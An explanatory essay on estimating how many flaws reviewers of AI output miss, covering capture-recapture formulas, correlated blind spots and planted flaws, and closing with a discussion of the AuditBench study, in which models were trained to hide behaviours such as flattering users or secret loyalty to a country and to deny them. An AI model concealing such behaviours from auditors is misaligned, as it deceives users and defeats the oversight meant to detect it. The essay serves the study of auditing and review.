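Suppose one analyst finds 12 flaws in a report, another finds ten, and six are on both lists. The first analyst found six of the second's ten flaws, which suggests a catch rate of 60%. If 12 flaws are 60% of the total, there are 20. The two analysts found 16 different flaws between them, so four remain. Webster and Kemp (2012), in *Estimating Omissions from Searches*, give the general formula:

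Total ≈ (found by A × found by B) / found by both

The estimate is very uncertain when the numbers are small, so Webster and Kemp calculate how probable each possible number of missed items is. If we start with no view about the total or the analysts' skill, their approach gives an average of about six missed flaws here, with a standard deviation of about five, so the true number could easily be zero or more than ten. For software inspections, *Predicting Defect Content and Quality Assurance Effectiveness by Combining Expert Judgment* (2014) says suitable estimates require at least four inspectors.

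More reviewers will not help if they all expect the same kinds of flaw. The capture-recapture formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find and that one reviewer finding a flaw does not change the chance that the other finds it. *On the estimation of population size from a post-stratified two sample capture-recapture* (Chatterjee and Bhuyan, 2017) notes that the two searches are often not independent in practice.

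Suppose the report really has 20 wrong figures and 15 faulty inferences, and both analysts believe that AI gets figures wrong but reasons well. They check only the figures. One finds 12 errors, the other finds 10, and six of these are the same. The formula still gives a total of 20 flaws with four missed, although the analysts have missed 19. It also puts the first analyst's catch rate at 60%, when the true rate is 12 out of 35, or 34%.

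More generally, let a be the chance that the first reviewer finds a particular flaw, and b the chance that the second does. With many flaws, the estimate approaches:

true total × (average of a × average of b) / (average of a × b)

If both reviewers tend to find the same flaws, the number of flaws on both lists, which is the formula's denominator, will be too large and the estimate will be too low. If one reviewer checks figures and the other checks reasoning, they will find more flaws between them, but few will be on both lists and the estimate will be too high. If no flaws are on both lists, the formula gives no estimate because it divides by zero.

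Planted flaws can reveal a shared blind spot. If the organisation also plants 20 wrong figures and 15 faulty inferences, and the first analyst again finds 12 figures and no inferences, the catch rate is 12 out of 35, or 34%. This analyst also found 12 real flaws, so the estimated total of real flaws is 12 divided by 0.34, or about 35. But this only works if somebody thinks to plant faulty inferences, and an organisation that shares its reviewers' expectations may plant only wrong figures.

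### When reviewers know that something is wrong

Planting flaws also changes what reviewers expect. An organisation that reviews 1,000 outputs a year would have to plant flaws in 5% of them to get 50 results. If the AI's own flaw rate is 1%, reviewers would then encounter flaws in about 6% of outputs. In Lijo's example, a reviewer who knew this would check for 9.8 minutes instead of 0.8 and catch 86% of flaws instead of 15%.

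If the organisation plants flaws all year round, the 86% is a fair measure, because reviewers will also catch more of the AI's own flaws. If it plants them only during an announced test month, the result is weak evidence of how reviewers perform in the other eleven. At a true flaw rate of 1%, however, a permanent programme adds about nine minutes of checking per output and saves only about four minutes of later trouble. Planting fewer flaws would distort the reviewers' expectations less, but the organisation would need longer to get a useful estimate.

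The effect should be greatest when people know that every item they examine has something wrong with it. Some tests of alignment auditing, in which investigators look for hidden or unintended behaviour in AI models, work this way. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained each of 56 models to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a particular country, and not to admit it. The investigator, an AI agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, was told to identify the planted behaviour. It made ten guesses after each investigation, and the researchers counted a success if any was right.

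The agent succeeded in 35.5% of investigations when it could only chat with the model, and in 58.0% with the best additional tool. The agent never had to decide whether anything was wrong, and had no reason to conclude early that the model was fine. It could make nine wrong guesses out of ten without penalty. An investigator who expects to find nothing in a routine audit might stop sooner, or dismiss the clue that would have led to the right guess. The success rates therefore probably overstate how often the same agent would discover and report such a behaviour if nobody had told it that it existed.

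This matters less for comparing tools, which was the researchers' main purpose, because the agent had the same expectation whichever tool it used. The averages also depend on which behaviours the researchers planted. With chat alone, the agent identified a behaviour concerning animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations, but a tendency to defer to users in only 17.

To test routine auditing, researchers would include some models with no planted behaviour, without telling investigators how many. Investigators could then report finding nothing, and the researchers could count false alarms as well as successes. Organisations can test their reviewers in the same way, by planting flaws in only a few outputs and telling reviewers that this happens throughout the year, but not when or how often. They also need a list of the planted flaws, so that somebody can remove the ones reviewers miss before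 anyone relies on the work.
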